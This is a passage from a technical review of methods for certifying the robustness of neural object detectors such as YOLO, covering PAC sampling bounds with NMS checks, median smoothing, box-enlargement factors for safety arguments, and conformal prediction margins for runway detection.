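- Throughout the region, the candidate has the right class, a score of at least 0.25 and an IoU of at least τ with the object.
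- Nowhere in the region does a box of the same class score at least as high as the candidate and overlap it by at least 0.45, yet have an IoU below τ with the object.

If such a candidate exists, NMS either keeps it or deletes it because a higher-scoring box overlaps it. Under the second condition, that other box is also good, so the planner receives a good box either way.

The calculation gives a lower bound on IoU, not just a yes or no. For each candidate box, the method finds the candidate's lowest IoU with the object and the lowest IoU of any box that could displace it, then takes the smaller value. If the candidate's IoU never drops below 0.8 but that of a box that could displace it can drop to 0.6, the candidate's bound is 0.6. The result is the largest bound over all candidates.

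The general-purpose solver Gurobi computes these minimums by solving a mixed-integer quadratic problem, in which variables restricted to 0 or 1 represent the choices in "maximum" and "minimum". To avoid the division in IoU, as Raviv and colleagues also do, the team has the solver minimize $I - tU$ for a trial threshold $t$, where $I$ and $U$ are the intersection and union. If the result is not negative, the IoU is always at least $t$. Repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds finds the largest such $t$ to within 0.00001 in 17 steps. Because the method first discards boxes that cannot interfere, checking one object takes an average of 4.9 seconds.

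The printed pseudocode wrongly compares each candidate only with rivals whose class is uncertain, leaving out rivals that certainly have the right class. In the earlier example, where B outscores A and NMS deletes A, both boxes have the right class. The pseudocode would never compare them, so it would report the object as safe. The definition in the main text does include such rivals, so the software may be correct, but any reimplementation should follow the definition.

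### Removing outputs that the network cannot produce

The region is too large because it lets all 2.1 million outputs vary independently. If the second part finds no safe candidate, the solver returns a combination of outputs that breaks the property, but the network may never produce anything like it. The third part estimates how far this combination is from any output the network can produce. If the distance is more than 0.01, the method removes a ball of that radius from the region and checks NMS again.

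Measuring the distance to the nearest sampled output would overstate it. With so many outputs, any two random draws lie far apart, so a large distance to the nearest sample is normal even for an output that the network can produce. Liu and colleagues correct for this with

$$r = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{B - C\,(A - B)}{1 + 2C}\right)$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are the distances from the suspicious output to the nearest and farthest of 2,000 new samples. $C$ is the largest value they find for nearest distance / (farthest − nearest) when measuring from sampled outputs instead. Suppose sampled outputs lie between 4 and 5 units from each other, so $C = 4$, and the suspicious output lies between 10 and 12 units from the samples. The radius is then (10 − 4 × 2)/9, or about 0.22, far less than the 10 units to the nearest sample. If the farthest sample were 13 units away, the radius would be 0 and nothing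 would be removed.

This part is also statistical. Each ball may contain up to 0.99% of random draws, in addition to the 0.99% that may fall outside the original region. One round of removal brings the total to 1.98% and similarly lowers the confidence from 99% to 98%. The result is a 98% guarantee at 98% confidence, using 30,000 + 5,000 + 2,000 = 37,000 draws.

When the method fails to certify an object after this one round, it reports "unsafe". This result corresponds to "unknown" in other verifiers, because the method has produced no image on which the detector fails.

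### Results on YOLOv3 to YOLO11

Liu and colleagues tested eight models from the YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 families on 100 COCO photographs containing 527 objects. They added uniform noise of at most 1/255 or 2/255, which is one or two brightness levels. To check the certificates, they ran each model on a million more noisy copies for each object and labelled the object robust or non-robust. The table gives counts for four of the larger models at an IoU threshold of 0.5, calculated from the published percentages.

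| Model | Noise (levels) | Robust objects | Robust and certified | Non-robust but certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1 | 374 | 358 | 2 |
| | 2 | 365 | 313 | 0 |
| YOLOv5x | 1 | 387 | 367 | 1 |
| | 2 | 372 | 337 | 1 |
| YOLOv8x | 1 | 385 | 366 | 0 |
| | 2 | 370 | 332 | 1 |
| YOLO11x | 1 | 390 | 370 | 4 |
| | 2 | 379 | 323 | 2 |

For YOLO11x at one level of noise, the method certified 374 of the 527 objects, or 71%. It failed to certify 20 robust objects at one level and 56 at two levels. The few certificates it gave to non-robust objects are not necessarily errors, because a certificate allows up to 2% of draws to fail, and an object that fails on a handful of the million copies is well within that limit. Liu and colleagues do not say how many failures make an object non-robust.

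More than a quarter of the objects are non-robust for YOLO11x, probably because the model already misses most of them in the clean photograph. Doubling the noise raises the number of non-robust objects only from 137 to 148, and the increase should be larger if noise caused most of these failures.

The team stopped at two levels of noise, arguing that larger noise makes the networks so fragile that a few samples are enough to find a failure. Their own counts show no sign of this between one and two levels. The Faster R-CNN detector that Görnhardt and colleagues tested also withstood random noise of up to four levels. Results at four levels would be more useful to an engineer because they would cover ordinary camera noise.

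Smaller experiments suggest that the method also works in other settings. On 40 images from the team's own vehicles, every object the method certified passed the check. On ten COCO images, the team tested for false alarms under uniform, Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise, and again no certificate failed. However, the reported percentages suggest there were only 13 or 14 robust cases for each kind of noise. The salt-and-pepper noise was also very mild, changing pixels by only one brightness level.

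### The distance to the worst case

Liu and colleagues also compared their IoU bounds with the lowest IoU a PGD attack could reach within the same noise limit. Their baseline for this comparison bounds the IoU directly from a million random draws. The table gives the range of the average difference from the PGD result across all eight models and both noise levels.

| IoU threshold | Three-part method | Million random draws |
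|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 to 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 to 0.46 | 0.47 to 0.57 |

These are absolute differences, so they do not show which value is higher. All the other evidence points to PGD's value being lower. A separate plot labels the difference as the team's bound minus PGD's, and all its values are positive. The three-part method also allows for combinations of outputs that no sample produced, so its bound should normally be lower than the baseline's. It can then be closer to PGD's value only if PGD's value is lower still. The size of the gap is less certain, because the differences in that plot are only 0.07 to 0.16, and Liu and colleagues do not explain why they don't match the table.

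So an attacker who stays within the noise limit can typically push the IoU far below the "lower bound". If the table is right, a box with a bound of 0.85 might drop to 0.4. That would make a bound meant to hold for every image in the perturbation set false, but a PAC bound can still be true, because random sampling practically never produces the images that PGD finds.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) calculates how much the cancellation described earlier for linear filters protects a classifier. For a linear classifier with random weights on $n$ input values, uniform noise has to be roughly $0.8\sqrt{n}$ times as strong as the worst-case change to alter the answer, up to a constant that depends on how often the noise should alter it. The paper extends the analysis to networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to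 the image, and its experiments on image classifiers agree with the analysis.

For a 640 × 640 colour image, $0.8\sqrt{n}$ is nearly 900. If only a 100 × 100 pixel patch affected the detection, it would be about 140. By this estimate, random noise would need a strength of more than 100 brightness levels to do the damage PGD does with one. A detector is not a linear classifier, and a network that relied on a single pixel would show no such gap. Still, given this estimate, it is unsurprising that even a million random draws fall far short of PGD's result.

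The guarantee from Liu and colleagues concerns random draws, so a higher bound is stronger. For example, guaranteeing that at least 98% of draws keep an IoU of 0.8 is stronger than guaranteeing the same for 0.7. By this measure the baseline's bounds are better, by 0.04 to 0.12 at a threshold of 0.5. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call their own bounds tighter, because those bounds lie closer to PGD's values.

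### What the three parts add to 459 draws

The zero-failure test gives a better guarantee, with far less computation, on whether random noise makes the detector lose an object. If the detector finds the object in all 459 random draws, the test shows with 99% confidence that the probability of finding it is at least 99%. For the 98% probability at 98% confidence that Liu and colleagues get from 37,000 draws, the test needs only 194. The million-draw baseline took an average of 444 to 618 seconds, depending on the model. At that speed, 459 draws take about a quarter of a second, while the three-part method took between 43 and 147 seconds.

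Most of this argument is in the paper's appendices. According to one, the sampling formula covers the highest or lowest value of any single quantity, which is the case $d = 1$. The best IoU after NMS is such a quantity, so the formula would certify it directly with 2,007 draws. According to another, the first two parts alone give a 99% guarantee at 99% confidence, so adding the third part weakens the guarantee but raises the IoU bounds by 0.08 to 0.17 on average.

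The claim that existing methods need far more samples depends on Liu and colleagues' assumption that direct sampling has to bound the IoU of all 25,200 candidate boxes at once. With $d = 25{,}200$, their formula requires about 11.6 million draws, and a million draws give only an 86% guarantee. Campi and Garatti's exact result reduces the requirement to about 1.3 million draws and raises the guarantee from a million draws to about 97%. Only one quantity matters here, and for that quantity a million draws without a miss show with 98% confidence that the probability of a miss is at most four in a million.

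The second part lets an engineer reuse the region of outputs for other questions, such as whether the class can change or a false box can appear, and Liu and colleagues describe both versions. But a tester can also save the raw outputs of the random draws and run any check on them later, as long as the confidence level accounts for the number of checks.

The NMS check is more useful when combined with a proof. It does not involve sampling, so it is as reliable as the region it receives. If bound propagation supplied a region that provably contains every output, the resulting proof would cover NMS, unlike those of Brückner and colleagues. Liu and colleagues tried something close to this on the six-layer runway network from Cohen and colleagues. They used sound methods throughout, and their third part raised the proved IoU bounds. However, the experiment did not test the NMS check, because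 that network outputs only one box. On a detector that needs thousands of branch-and-bound pieces, several seconds of solver time per piece could total hours.

### Whether the certificates are unsound

Brückner and colleagues mention the method in one sentence. They acknowledge that it scales to larger architectures but write that it "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". They give no example of a false certificate and do not say whether they ran the software.

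The charge is correct if "robust" means that no image in the perturbation set causes a miss. Sampling cannot establish that, and the PGD results show that many of the IoU bounds do not hold for the whole set. Liu and colleagues say that PAC methods cannot give deterministic guarantees, and they list the assumed noise distribution as a limitation. They argue that a detector is acceptable in practice if it has a high probability of withstanding common disturbances such as sensor noise, and that demanding complete robustness often makes a network perform much worse.

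A reader who sees only the results could easily mistake them for worst-case proofs, because the algorithm returns "safe", the tables report "certified robust accuracy", and the main comparison compares a statement about random noise with an attack.

The phrase "even for small models" is harder to justify. For small networks, Liu and colleagues replace the sampled distance in the third part with one computed from linear relaxation. They wrongly describe this in their theorem as the exact distance to the nearest possible output, when a relaxation gives only a lower bound. The error is harmless, because a ball with too small a radius never removes an output that the network can produce. The omission in the NMS pseudocode would better support the criticism, because software that implemented the pseudocode as written could issue false certificates for a network of any size.

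A PAC guarantee therefore suits sensor noise with a well-measured distribution, but offers almost no protection against a disturbance that someone chooses. Many disturbances fall between these two cases. For example, nobody chooses dirt on a lens or an unusual reflection, but no simple noise distribution describes them either.

The number of draws needed also depends on the required failure rate. A limit of 2% per frame, if it held for every image, would satisfy Borg and colleagues' requirement that at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m be missed. Establishing a limit of one in a billion for a single photograph would take 4.6 billion draws without a miss, or roughly a month of computing at the baseline's speed.

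Sampling can also extend a guarantee from one photograph to many. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* draws a random set of inputs for a classifier and runs a worst-case robustness check on each one. The number of inputs it needs does not depend on their dimension. In the simplest version, an engineer would draw 459 runway photographs at random from those the aircraft will encounter and prove each one robust. With 99% confidence, at most 1% of such photographs would then have a harmful change within the noise limit. Liu and colleagues name the combination of attacks and sampling as future work. Full-size detectors still lack a check that can prove a photograph robust, because PGD can only show that a photograph is not robust.

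## Certifying a smoothed version of the detector

Median smoothing protects against deliberately chosen input changes, which a PAC guarantee does not, but it requires replacing the detector. The new detector runs the original on many noisy copies of the image and outputs the median of each box coordinate. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Detection as Regression* as the first certified defence for object detectors. Median smoothing uses only the original detector's inputs and final outputs, so it works on any architecture and its certificates cover NMS.

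### Why the mean gives weak bounds

The method comes from image classification, where randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and averages the results. Let $f(x)$ be one output of the detector, such as the position of a box's right edge, and let $G$ be noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The averaged output is $g(x) = \mathrm{E}[f(x+G)]$. If $f$ always lies between $l$ and $u$, then for any change δ to the image

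$$g(x+\delta) \;\le\; l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{g(x)-l}{u-l}\right) + \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The lower limit has a minus sign in place of the plus.

This works for a class probability, which lies between 0 and 1, but a box edge in an image 640 pixels wide can be anywhere from 0 to 640. If the detector puts the edge at pixel 320 in every noisy copy, and the change δ has an L2 norm of σ, the formula guarantees only that the mean stays between 102 and 538.

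The range is so wide because the formula uses only the mean. The mean is the same whether an edge is at 320 in every copy or at 0 in half the copies and 640 in the other half. In the second case, a change of size σ could put the edge at 640 in 84% of the copies, which would move the mean to 538. The bound has to cover this possibility even when the edge is at 320 in every copy.

### The percentile formula

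A median depends on how closely the copies agree, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. Let $h_p(x)$ be the $p$-th percentile of $f(x+G)$, so the median is $h_{0.5}(x)$. Chiang and colleagues prove that for every change with an L2 norm below ε,

$$h_{\underline{p}}(x) \le h_p(x+\delta) \le h_{\overline{p}}(x), \qquad \underline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \tfrac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right), \quad \overline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

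For the median, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.25, the two percentiles are $\Phi(-1)$ and $\Phi(1)$, or 15.9% and 84.1%. So if the right edge falls between 317 and 323 in the middle 68% of the noisy copies, no change of size ε can move the median outside that range.

The proof uses no property of the network. Suppose the 84.1st percentile is 323, so the detector places the edge at 323 or further left on 84.1% of the noisy copies. Adding δ to the image shifts the centre of the noise by one standard deviation, which can lower the probability of an event from 84.1% to 50% at worst. The detector therefore still places the edge at 323 or further left on at least half of the new copies, so the new median cannot exceed 323.

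In practice, the percentiles must be estimated from a finite sample. Chiang and colleagues use σ = 0.25, ε = 0.36 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. The exact percentiles for these settings are 7.5% and 92.5%. To be 99.999% sure that each limit is wide enough, the limits must be roughly the 100th values from either end of the sorted list, or about the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sample. The certificate applies to the exact median, which the running system only estimates, so the reported box could occasionally fall slightly outside the certified range.

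### From a list of boxes to a vector

The formula needs one number per output, but a detector returns a list whose length and order can differ between copies. Suppose the detector finds a car in every copy but finds a dog to its left in only some. In a list sorted from left to right, the car is second when the dog is detected and first when it isn't. The first position then mixes the dog's coordinates with the car's, so its percentiles are useless.

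To deal with this, Chiang and colleagues divide the boxes into bins by class label and by which cell of a 3 × 3 grid contains the box's centre, then sort each bin by position. The dog now has its own bin, so it can't affect the car. Every position in a bin holds five numbers, the four edges and the label, and the method treats each number as a separate output. A label counts as certified only if its lower and upper limits are equal.

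When a copy has fewer boxes than another, the method fills the empty positions with infinity, so vanishing boxes need no special rule. If a box is missing from more than half of the copies, its median is infinite and the smoothed detector does not report it. If it is missing from more than about 5% of them, the upper limit is infinite, and the detector may report the box but can't certify it. This would not work with a mean, because a single copy without the box would make the mean infinite.

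The finite limits on the four edges then give a worst-case IoU with the ground truth. Chiang and colleagues find it with the 16-box check that Cohen and colleagues later used in VerifIoU.

Because the smoothed detector takes the median of each edge separately, it can report a box that the original detector found in none of the copies. Suppose the original detector places a box from 0 to 10 in a third of the copies, from 5 to 30 in another third, and from 20 to 25 in the rest. The median left edge is 5 and the median right edge is 25, so the smoothed detector reports a box from 5 to 25.

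### Accuracy and certificates in 2020

The main experiment ran YOLOv3, pretrained on COCO, on 5,000 test images. A separate network removed most of the noise from each copy before detection, because YOLOv3 had not been trained on such noisy images. The table reports average precision (AP) at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Certified AP is a lower bound on AP under any change with ε = 0.36.

| Detector | AP | Certified AP |
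|---|---|---|
| Original YOLOv3 | 48.7% | none |
| Smoothed, sorted by score, no bins | 17.6% | 1.2% |
| Smoothed, sorted by position, both kinds of bin | 32.0% | 4.2% |
| The same without the denoiser | 9.5% | 0.4% |

Part of the drop from 48.7% to 32.0% may come from how Chiang and colleagues measured AP. They computed precision and recall at only five score cut-offs, the lowest 0.1, and added up the area under the resulting steps. The five published precision-recall pairs give 32.0%, so this figure leaves out any objects found only at lower cut-offs. If the original detector's AP uses the full curve, the comparison overstates the loss.

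At a score cut-off of 0.8, the best smoothed detector had a precision of 91.9% and a recall of 20.9% on clean images. Its certified precision was 29.7% and its certified recall was 11.4%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 raised clean recall to 37.9%, but certified recall only to 14.7%. About 85% of the objects therefore had no certificate at any of the five cut-offs, whereas some requirements for pedestrian detection allow a detector to miss at most 7%.

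Chiang and colleagues also varied ε at the 0.8 cut-off. These figures come from the first 500 images, which is probably why they differ slightly from the others.

| ε | Percentiles for the median | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | none | 89.3% | 16.1% |
| 0.10 | 34.5 and 65.5 | 63.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 15.9 and 84.1 | 41.4% | 10.8% |
| 0.36 | 7.5 and 92.5 | 28.9% | 9.1% |
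| 0.50 | 2.3 and 97.7 | 15.8% | 6.8% |

Precision falls faster than recall because the calculation must count every box that could appear. At ε = 0.36, a box present in only 10% of the copies does not appear in the clean output, but an allowed change might make it appear. For every 100 real objects, the number of possible detections rises from 18 on clean images to 32 at ε = 0.36 and 43 at ε = 0.50.

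Detectors with a higher AP before smoothing did not have a higher certified AP. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN both started with a higher AP than YOLOv3, but their certified AP was only 1.7% and 1.5%.

An attack on the smoothed detector lowered its recall by only 1.1%, and Chiang and colleagues conclude that their bounds are probably quite loose. But the attack estimated its gradient roughly, using five noisy copies of the image at each of 20 steps, while the smoothed detector uses 2,000 copies. A stronger attack might have lowered recall further, so the true robustness could be anywhere between the certified bound and the attack result.

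### What the guarantee costs

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels. The certified changes are far smaller. For a 416 × 416 colour image, a common input size for YOLOv3, the limit of ε = 0.36 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of an eighth of a level. Brightening the whole image by one level has a norm of 2.8, almost eight times the limit. An attacker who changes only a 10 × 10 pixel patch can alter those pixels by about five levels and stay within the limit.

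Changes about this faint can still do harm, as the attacks by Lébé and colleagues on runway images showed. But to cover a change in exposure or noise in every pixel, an engineer would need a much larger ε, and therefore much stronger smoothing noise. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), which applies smoothing to predicted walking paths, explains that with infinite noise the predictor always gives the same output, so its bounds are as tight as possible. A detector smoothed this way would be perfectly certified but useless, because its output would not depend on the image.

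Smoothing also takes time, since every image needs 2,000 runs of the detector. At the speed of Liu and colleagues' million-draw tests, that takes about a second, plus the time for denoising. A car at 60 km/h covers 17 m in that second. Using fewer copies would be faster but would widen the sample limits.

The smoothed detector computes the box and its limits from the same 2,000 copies. A system could compute these limits for each camera frame while running, without knowing the ground truth, and a planner could steer around the outermost edges they allow. The certificate holds for any change whose norm is below ε, however an attacker chooses it.

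But these guarantees apply only to the smoothed detector. An engineer can't use them to approve the original YOLOv3, so a system that ran the original for speed would have no certificate.

### When the car ahead turns or moves

In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended median smoothing to 3D boxes and to physical movement. Their detectors locate the car ahead using a camera, a LiDAR (a laser scanner that returns a cloud of 3D points) or both. The car may turn by up to 30° either way, or its distance may vary between 10 and 15 m.

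A turn of several degrees changes the image far too much for a single certificate. The team therefore divides the 60° range into 600 pieces and measures how much the sensor data change across each piece. If the largest change is $M_x$ for the image and $M_p$ for the point cloud, and the two kinds of noise have standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_p$, the ratio ε/σ in the percentile formula becomes

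$$\sqrt{\frac{M_x^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{M_p^2}{\sigma_p^2}}$$

If the image changes by 0.15 and the point cloud by 0.20, and both standard deviations are 0.25, the ratio is 1 and the percentiles are again 15.9% and 84.1%. With 1,000 noisy copies per piece, one scene needs 600,000 runs. The method also assumes that the data change no more inside a piece than between its two ends, which Huang and colleagues checked only by experiment. For the same kind of problem, Durand and colleagues used a Lipschitz constant to bound the change between samples.

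The table shows results for turns of up to 20° in 62 simulated scenes. "Tested" is the share of scenes in which the smoothed detector passed at every angle tried, in steps of 0.01°.

| Detector | Sensors | Confidence ≥ 0.8: tested | Certified | IoU ≥ 0.5: tested | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 80.7% | 75.8% | 74.2% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 50.0% | 98.4% | 69.4% |
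| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The confidence certificates are close to the tested results, but the IoU certificates often aren't. On IoU, MonoCon passed the test in 74% of scenes, but the method certified none. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues bound the intersection and the union separately, as the naive method for small networks does.

A planner needs a confident box in the right place, and one certificate covers confidence while the other covers position. SECOND has a certified position in every scene, but in every scene its confidence falls below the cut-off at some angle. For CLOCs at turns of up to 30°, the two certificates hold in 50.0% and 53.2% of scenes. Huang and colleagues do not report the share of scenes with both, which could be anywhere from 3% to 50%.

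Smoothing did not always make CLOCs more robust. The original version's confidence stayed above 0.8 in every scene at turns of up to 20°, but in only 3% of scenes at 30°. The smoothed version's confidence stayed above 0.8 in half of the scenes in both cases.

These detectors had an easier task than YOLOv3 on COCO. The camera images were only 64 × 87 pixels, the method certified one car at a time, and all four detectors had perfect average precision on the simulated test data. Huang and colleagues also trained the detectors on noisy data, a step Chiang and colleagues avoided.

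### The comparison by Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues compared median smoothing with their own three-part sampling method, which leaves the detector unchanged. They ran YOLO11x on 50 COCO images with Gaussian noise that had a standard deviation of one third of the noise limit. The certified IoU bounds are again compared by their average difference from the lowest IoU that a PGD attack reached. "Confirmed" is the share of certified objects that counted as robust in the check.

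| Noise limit | IoU threshold | Difference: three-part | Difference: smoothing | Confirmed: three-part | Confirmed: smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 99% | 99% |
| | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 98% | 98% |
| 2/255 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 100% | 96% |
| | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 100% | 97% |

Liu and colleagues' method has the higher confirmed share in two of the four rows and an equal share in the other two, though they write that it is higher "in most cases".

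The comparison also doesn't test the main advantage of smoothing, its guarantee against the worst change within an L2 limit. The account of the experiment gives neither the L2 radius nor the number of copies used for smoothing. It also doesn't make clear whether the final check ran the smoothed detector or the original. If it ran the original, the 3% to 4% of unconfirmed objects are not false certificates, because smoothing's guarantee doesn't cover that detector.

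Liu and colleagues argue that smoothing would need about 3.9 billion noisy copies, assuming a radius six times the standard deviation of the noise. The upper percentile is then $\Phi(6)$, which leaves out only one copy in a billion, so estimating it takes billions of copies. Chiang and colleagues chose a radius 1.44 times the standard deviation, and 2,000 copies were enough. The objection is therefore correct when the radius is large relative to the noise. Stronger noise reduces the number of copies needed but makes the detector less accurate.

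### Where smoothing stands in 2026

In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues described certified defences for detection as "still at an early stage". The smoothing method they discuss is still the one from 2020, and they say its 2,000 runs per image are the obstacle to using it in systems that need quick answers.

Most of the newer research improves smoothing for other tasks. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and tests this on ImageNet classification. A better denoiser should help detectors too, since the simple one used in 2020 more than tripled the smoothed AP. But diffusion models are slow. In *DiffSmooth* (2023), classifying 10,000 copies of one ImageNet picture took 11 seconds, but denoising them took 553, even with a single denoising step per copy. At that rate, denoising 2,000 copies would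 take almost two minutes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed for certification, but for classifiers.

Median smoothing has also been applied to networks that score image quality. *FS-IQA* (2025) adds noise to the features that a network extracts from the image rather than to the image itself, so only the last part of the network has to process every noisy copy. The certificate bounds the effect of a change in the features, so it covers a change in the image only if there is also a bound on how much that change can alter the features.

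LipSSD's constrained layers provide such a limit, but its box-regression head is unconstrained. Combining these layers with a smoothed head might make it possible to certify box positions without running the whole detector 2,000 times. Lébé and colleagues consider Lipschitz constraints a promising route to certified detectors, but report that nobody has yet certified one.

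## Turning a verification result into a safety argument

A planner cannot use a certified IoU directly. Even if a box is proven to keep an IoU of at least 0.5 with a pedestrian, up to half of the pedestrian can be outside it, while the hazard analysis required the box to contain the whole pedestrian. One remedy is to enlarge every box by a fixed factor before the planner receives it. In *Unaligned but Safe* (2022), Schuster, Seferis and colleagues worked out how large the factor must be.

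### From overlap to coverage

Suppose an object spans pixels 0 to 10 and the predicted box covers only its left half, from 0 to 5. The heights match, so the IoU is 0.5. The enlargement keeps the centre of the box in place, at 2.5, so the right edge reaches pixel 10 only when half the width has grown from 2.5 to 7.5, a factor of 3. The enlarged box runs from −5 to 10. If the box covers the left fraction $t$ of an object of length 1, the same steps give

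$$k = \frac{1 - t/2}{t/2} = \frac{2}{t} - 1$$

Schuster and colleagues prove that no box with an IoU of at least $t$ needs a larger factor in width or height. The union is at least as large as the object, so the shared area must be at least a fraction $t$ of the object's area. The shared region is no taller than the object, so its width must be at least $t$ times the object's width. It needs the most enlargement to cover the object when it touches one side of the object, as in the example. The predicted box contains the shared region, and still contains it when both are enlarged by the same factor, so the enlarged box also covers the object.

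The formula also gives the certified IoU needed for a chosen enlargement factor. A system that enlarges its boxes by a factor of 1.5 needs a certified IoU of 2/(1 + 1.5) = 0.8.

The software cannot identify which boxes fail to cover their objects, so it has to enlarge all of them. At $t = 0.5$, even a perfect box grows to nine times its area. A parked car 1.8 m wide becomes an obstacle 5.4 m wide that blocks about half of the next lane. The effect on distance can be worse. In the earlier camera example, a pedestrian 30 m away is 57 pixels tall, with feet 50 pixels below the horizon. Tripling the height of the box moves its bottom edge down by another 57 pixels, and software that computes distance from that edge would place the pedestrian 14 m away.

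To see how often such factors are needed, Schuster and colleagues ran a small YOLOv5 on images from the CARLA driving simulator and measured how much the bounding boxes of cars had to be enlarged. The table gives the factors for width.

| IoU at least | Worst case | Largest measured | Average measured | Area of a perfect box after worst-case enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 | 9.0 times |
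| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 3.4 times |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.5 times |

Most cars needed almost no enlargement, but a factor slightly above the average would not fully cover every car. At an IoU of 0.5, the largest measured factor is ten standard deviations above the average. The team also lists a margin of six standard deviations above the average, but this gives a factor of only 1.78, which would have left part of at least one car uncovered. The measurements also come from the detector's training images, where its boxes are probably better than on new images.

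A verifier often provides more information than the IoU. In the earlier example of a 10 × 10 object whose box edges can each move by 1 pixel, the certified IoU was 0.64, which requires enlarging the box by a factor of 2.1. But the edge ranges show that no box edge is ever more than 1 pixel inside the object, so adding 1 pixel on each side is enough. A perfect box then grows to 12 × 12 instead of 21 × 21. An engineer who has the edge ranges should use them instead of the IoU to set the margin in the safety argument.

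### What the planner's buffer contributes

Planners usually keep some distance from every box anyway, and this buffer can replace part of the enlargement. If the planner adds a buffer $X$ on each side and the widest object of the class has width $W$, Schuster and colleagues reduce the factor to

$$k_{\text{res}} = \max\!\left(\frac{2}{t} - 1 - \frac{2X}{W},\ 1\right)$$

They take the largest car that German traffic law allows, 7 m long and 2.5 m wide, and view it from the angle at which it looks widest, where its apparent width is its 7.43 m diagonal. A buffer of 50 cm lowers the factor at $t = 0.5$ from 3 to only 2.87. At an IoU of 0.9, a buffer of 0.82 m removes the need to enlarge the width.

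These figures are safe but higher than necessary. The formula divides the buffer by the width of the car, but the enlargement applies to the predicted box, which in the worst case is only $t$ times as wide. Correcting this lowers the factor from 2.87 to 2.73. The correction matters more when the buffer alone must cover the part of the object outside the predicted box. That part is never wider than $(1-t)W$, so at $t = 0.5$ a buffer of 3.7 m is enough for the widest car, half of what the formula requires. A pedestrian half a metre wide can stick out by at most 25 cm, which a 50 cm buffer covers with no enlargement of the width.

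The reduced factor becomes too small if the planner later shrinks its buffer, for example to pass through a narrow gap.

### Margins from calibration data

Conformal prediction sets the margin from measured errors instead of a worst case. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 on LARD images. The paper's landing system crops the image around the box, and a second network detects the runway's corners in the crop. The crop has to contain the whole runway, because the position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. It also has to stay small, because resizing a larger crop makes the detected corners less precise.

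The method needs labelled calibration images that the detector has not seen in training. For each image, the engineer records how far each edge of the predicted box falls short of the runway. For the left edge this is

$$r = \hat{x}_{\min} - x_{\min}$$

where $\hat{x}_{\min}$ is the predicted position and $x_{\min}$ the true one. A positive value means that part of the runway is outside the box. With $n$ calibration images and an allowed failure share α, the margin for that edge is the shortfall at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha/4) \rceil$ when the engineer sorts all $n$ from smallest to largest. A second version divides each shortfall by the width or height of the box, so that larger boxes get larger margins.

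With 99 calibration images and α = 0.3, the margin for each edge is the 93rd smallest shortfall. If a new image comes from the same source, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the margin is large enough with probability at least 93%. Each edge may fail in up to 7.5% of images, so the box covers the runway in at least 70% of images, even if no two edges fail on the same image.

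| Detector | Margin | Runways fully covered | Average margin per side | Average growth of the box | mAP before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 1.16 times | 96.9%, 92.7% |
| YOLOv5 | Proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 1.13 times | 96.9%, 96.2% |
| YOLOv6 | Fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 1.13 times | 98.1%, 95.1% |
| YOLOv6 | Proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 1.11 times | 98.1%, 96.7% |

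All four versions exceed the 70% target, probably because the edges sometimes fail together. The boxes grow by 11% to 16% in each direction, compared with the 200% that the worst-case theorem requires at an IoU of 0.5.

The team also introduces a stricter average precision, which counts a box as correct only if it covers the whole runway as well as overlapping it enough. The original YOLOv5 scores 0.8% on this measure and YOLOv6 scores 1.3%, although both score above 96% on ordinary mAP. Margins raise the stricter scores to between 53% and 57%. These scores are lower than the share of runways fully covered because a box that cuts off part of the runway counts as both a false alarm and a miss. The score is therefore roughly the square of that share (0.77² is 0.59). By the same estimate, about one in ten of the original boxes covered its whole runway.

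A crop that cuts off part of the runway in a quarter of images would hardly be acceptable for a landing system. A stricter target needs larger margins and more calibration images. The ranking has to contain the required position, so the number of calibration images, $n$, must be at least $4/\alpha - 1$. That is 399 images for 99% coverage and 3,999 for 99.9%. The second figure exceeds the study's whole test set of 2,315 images.

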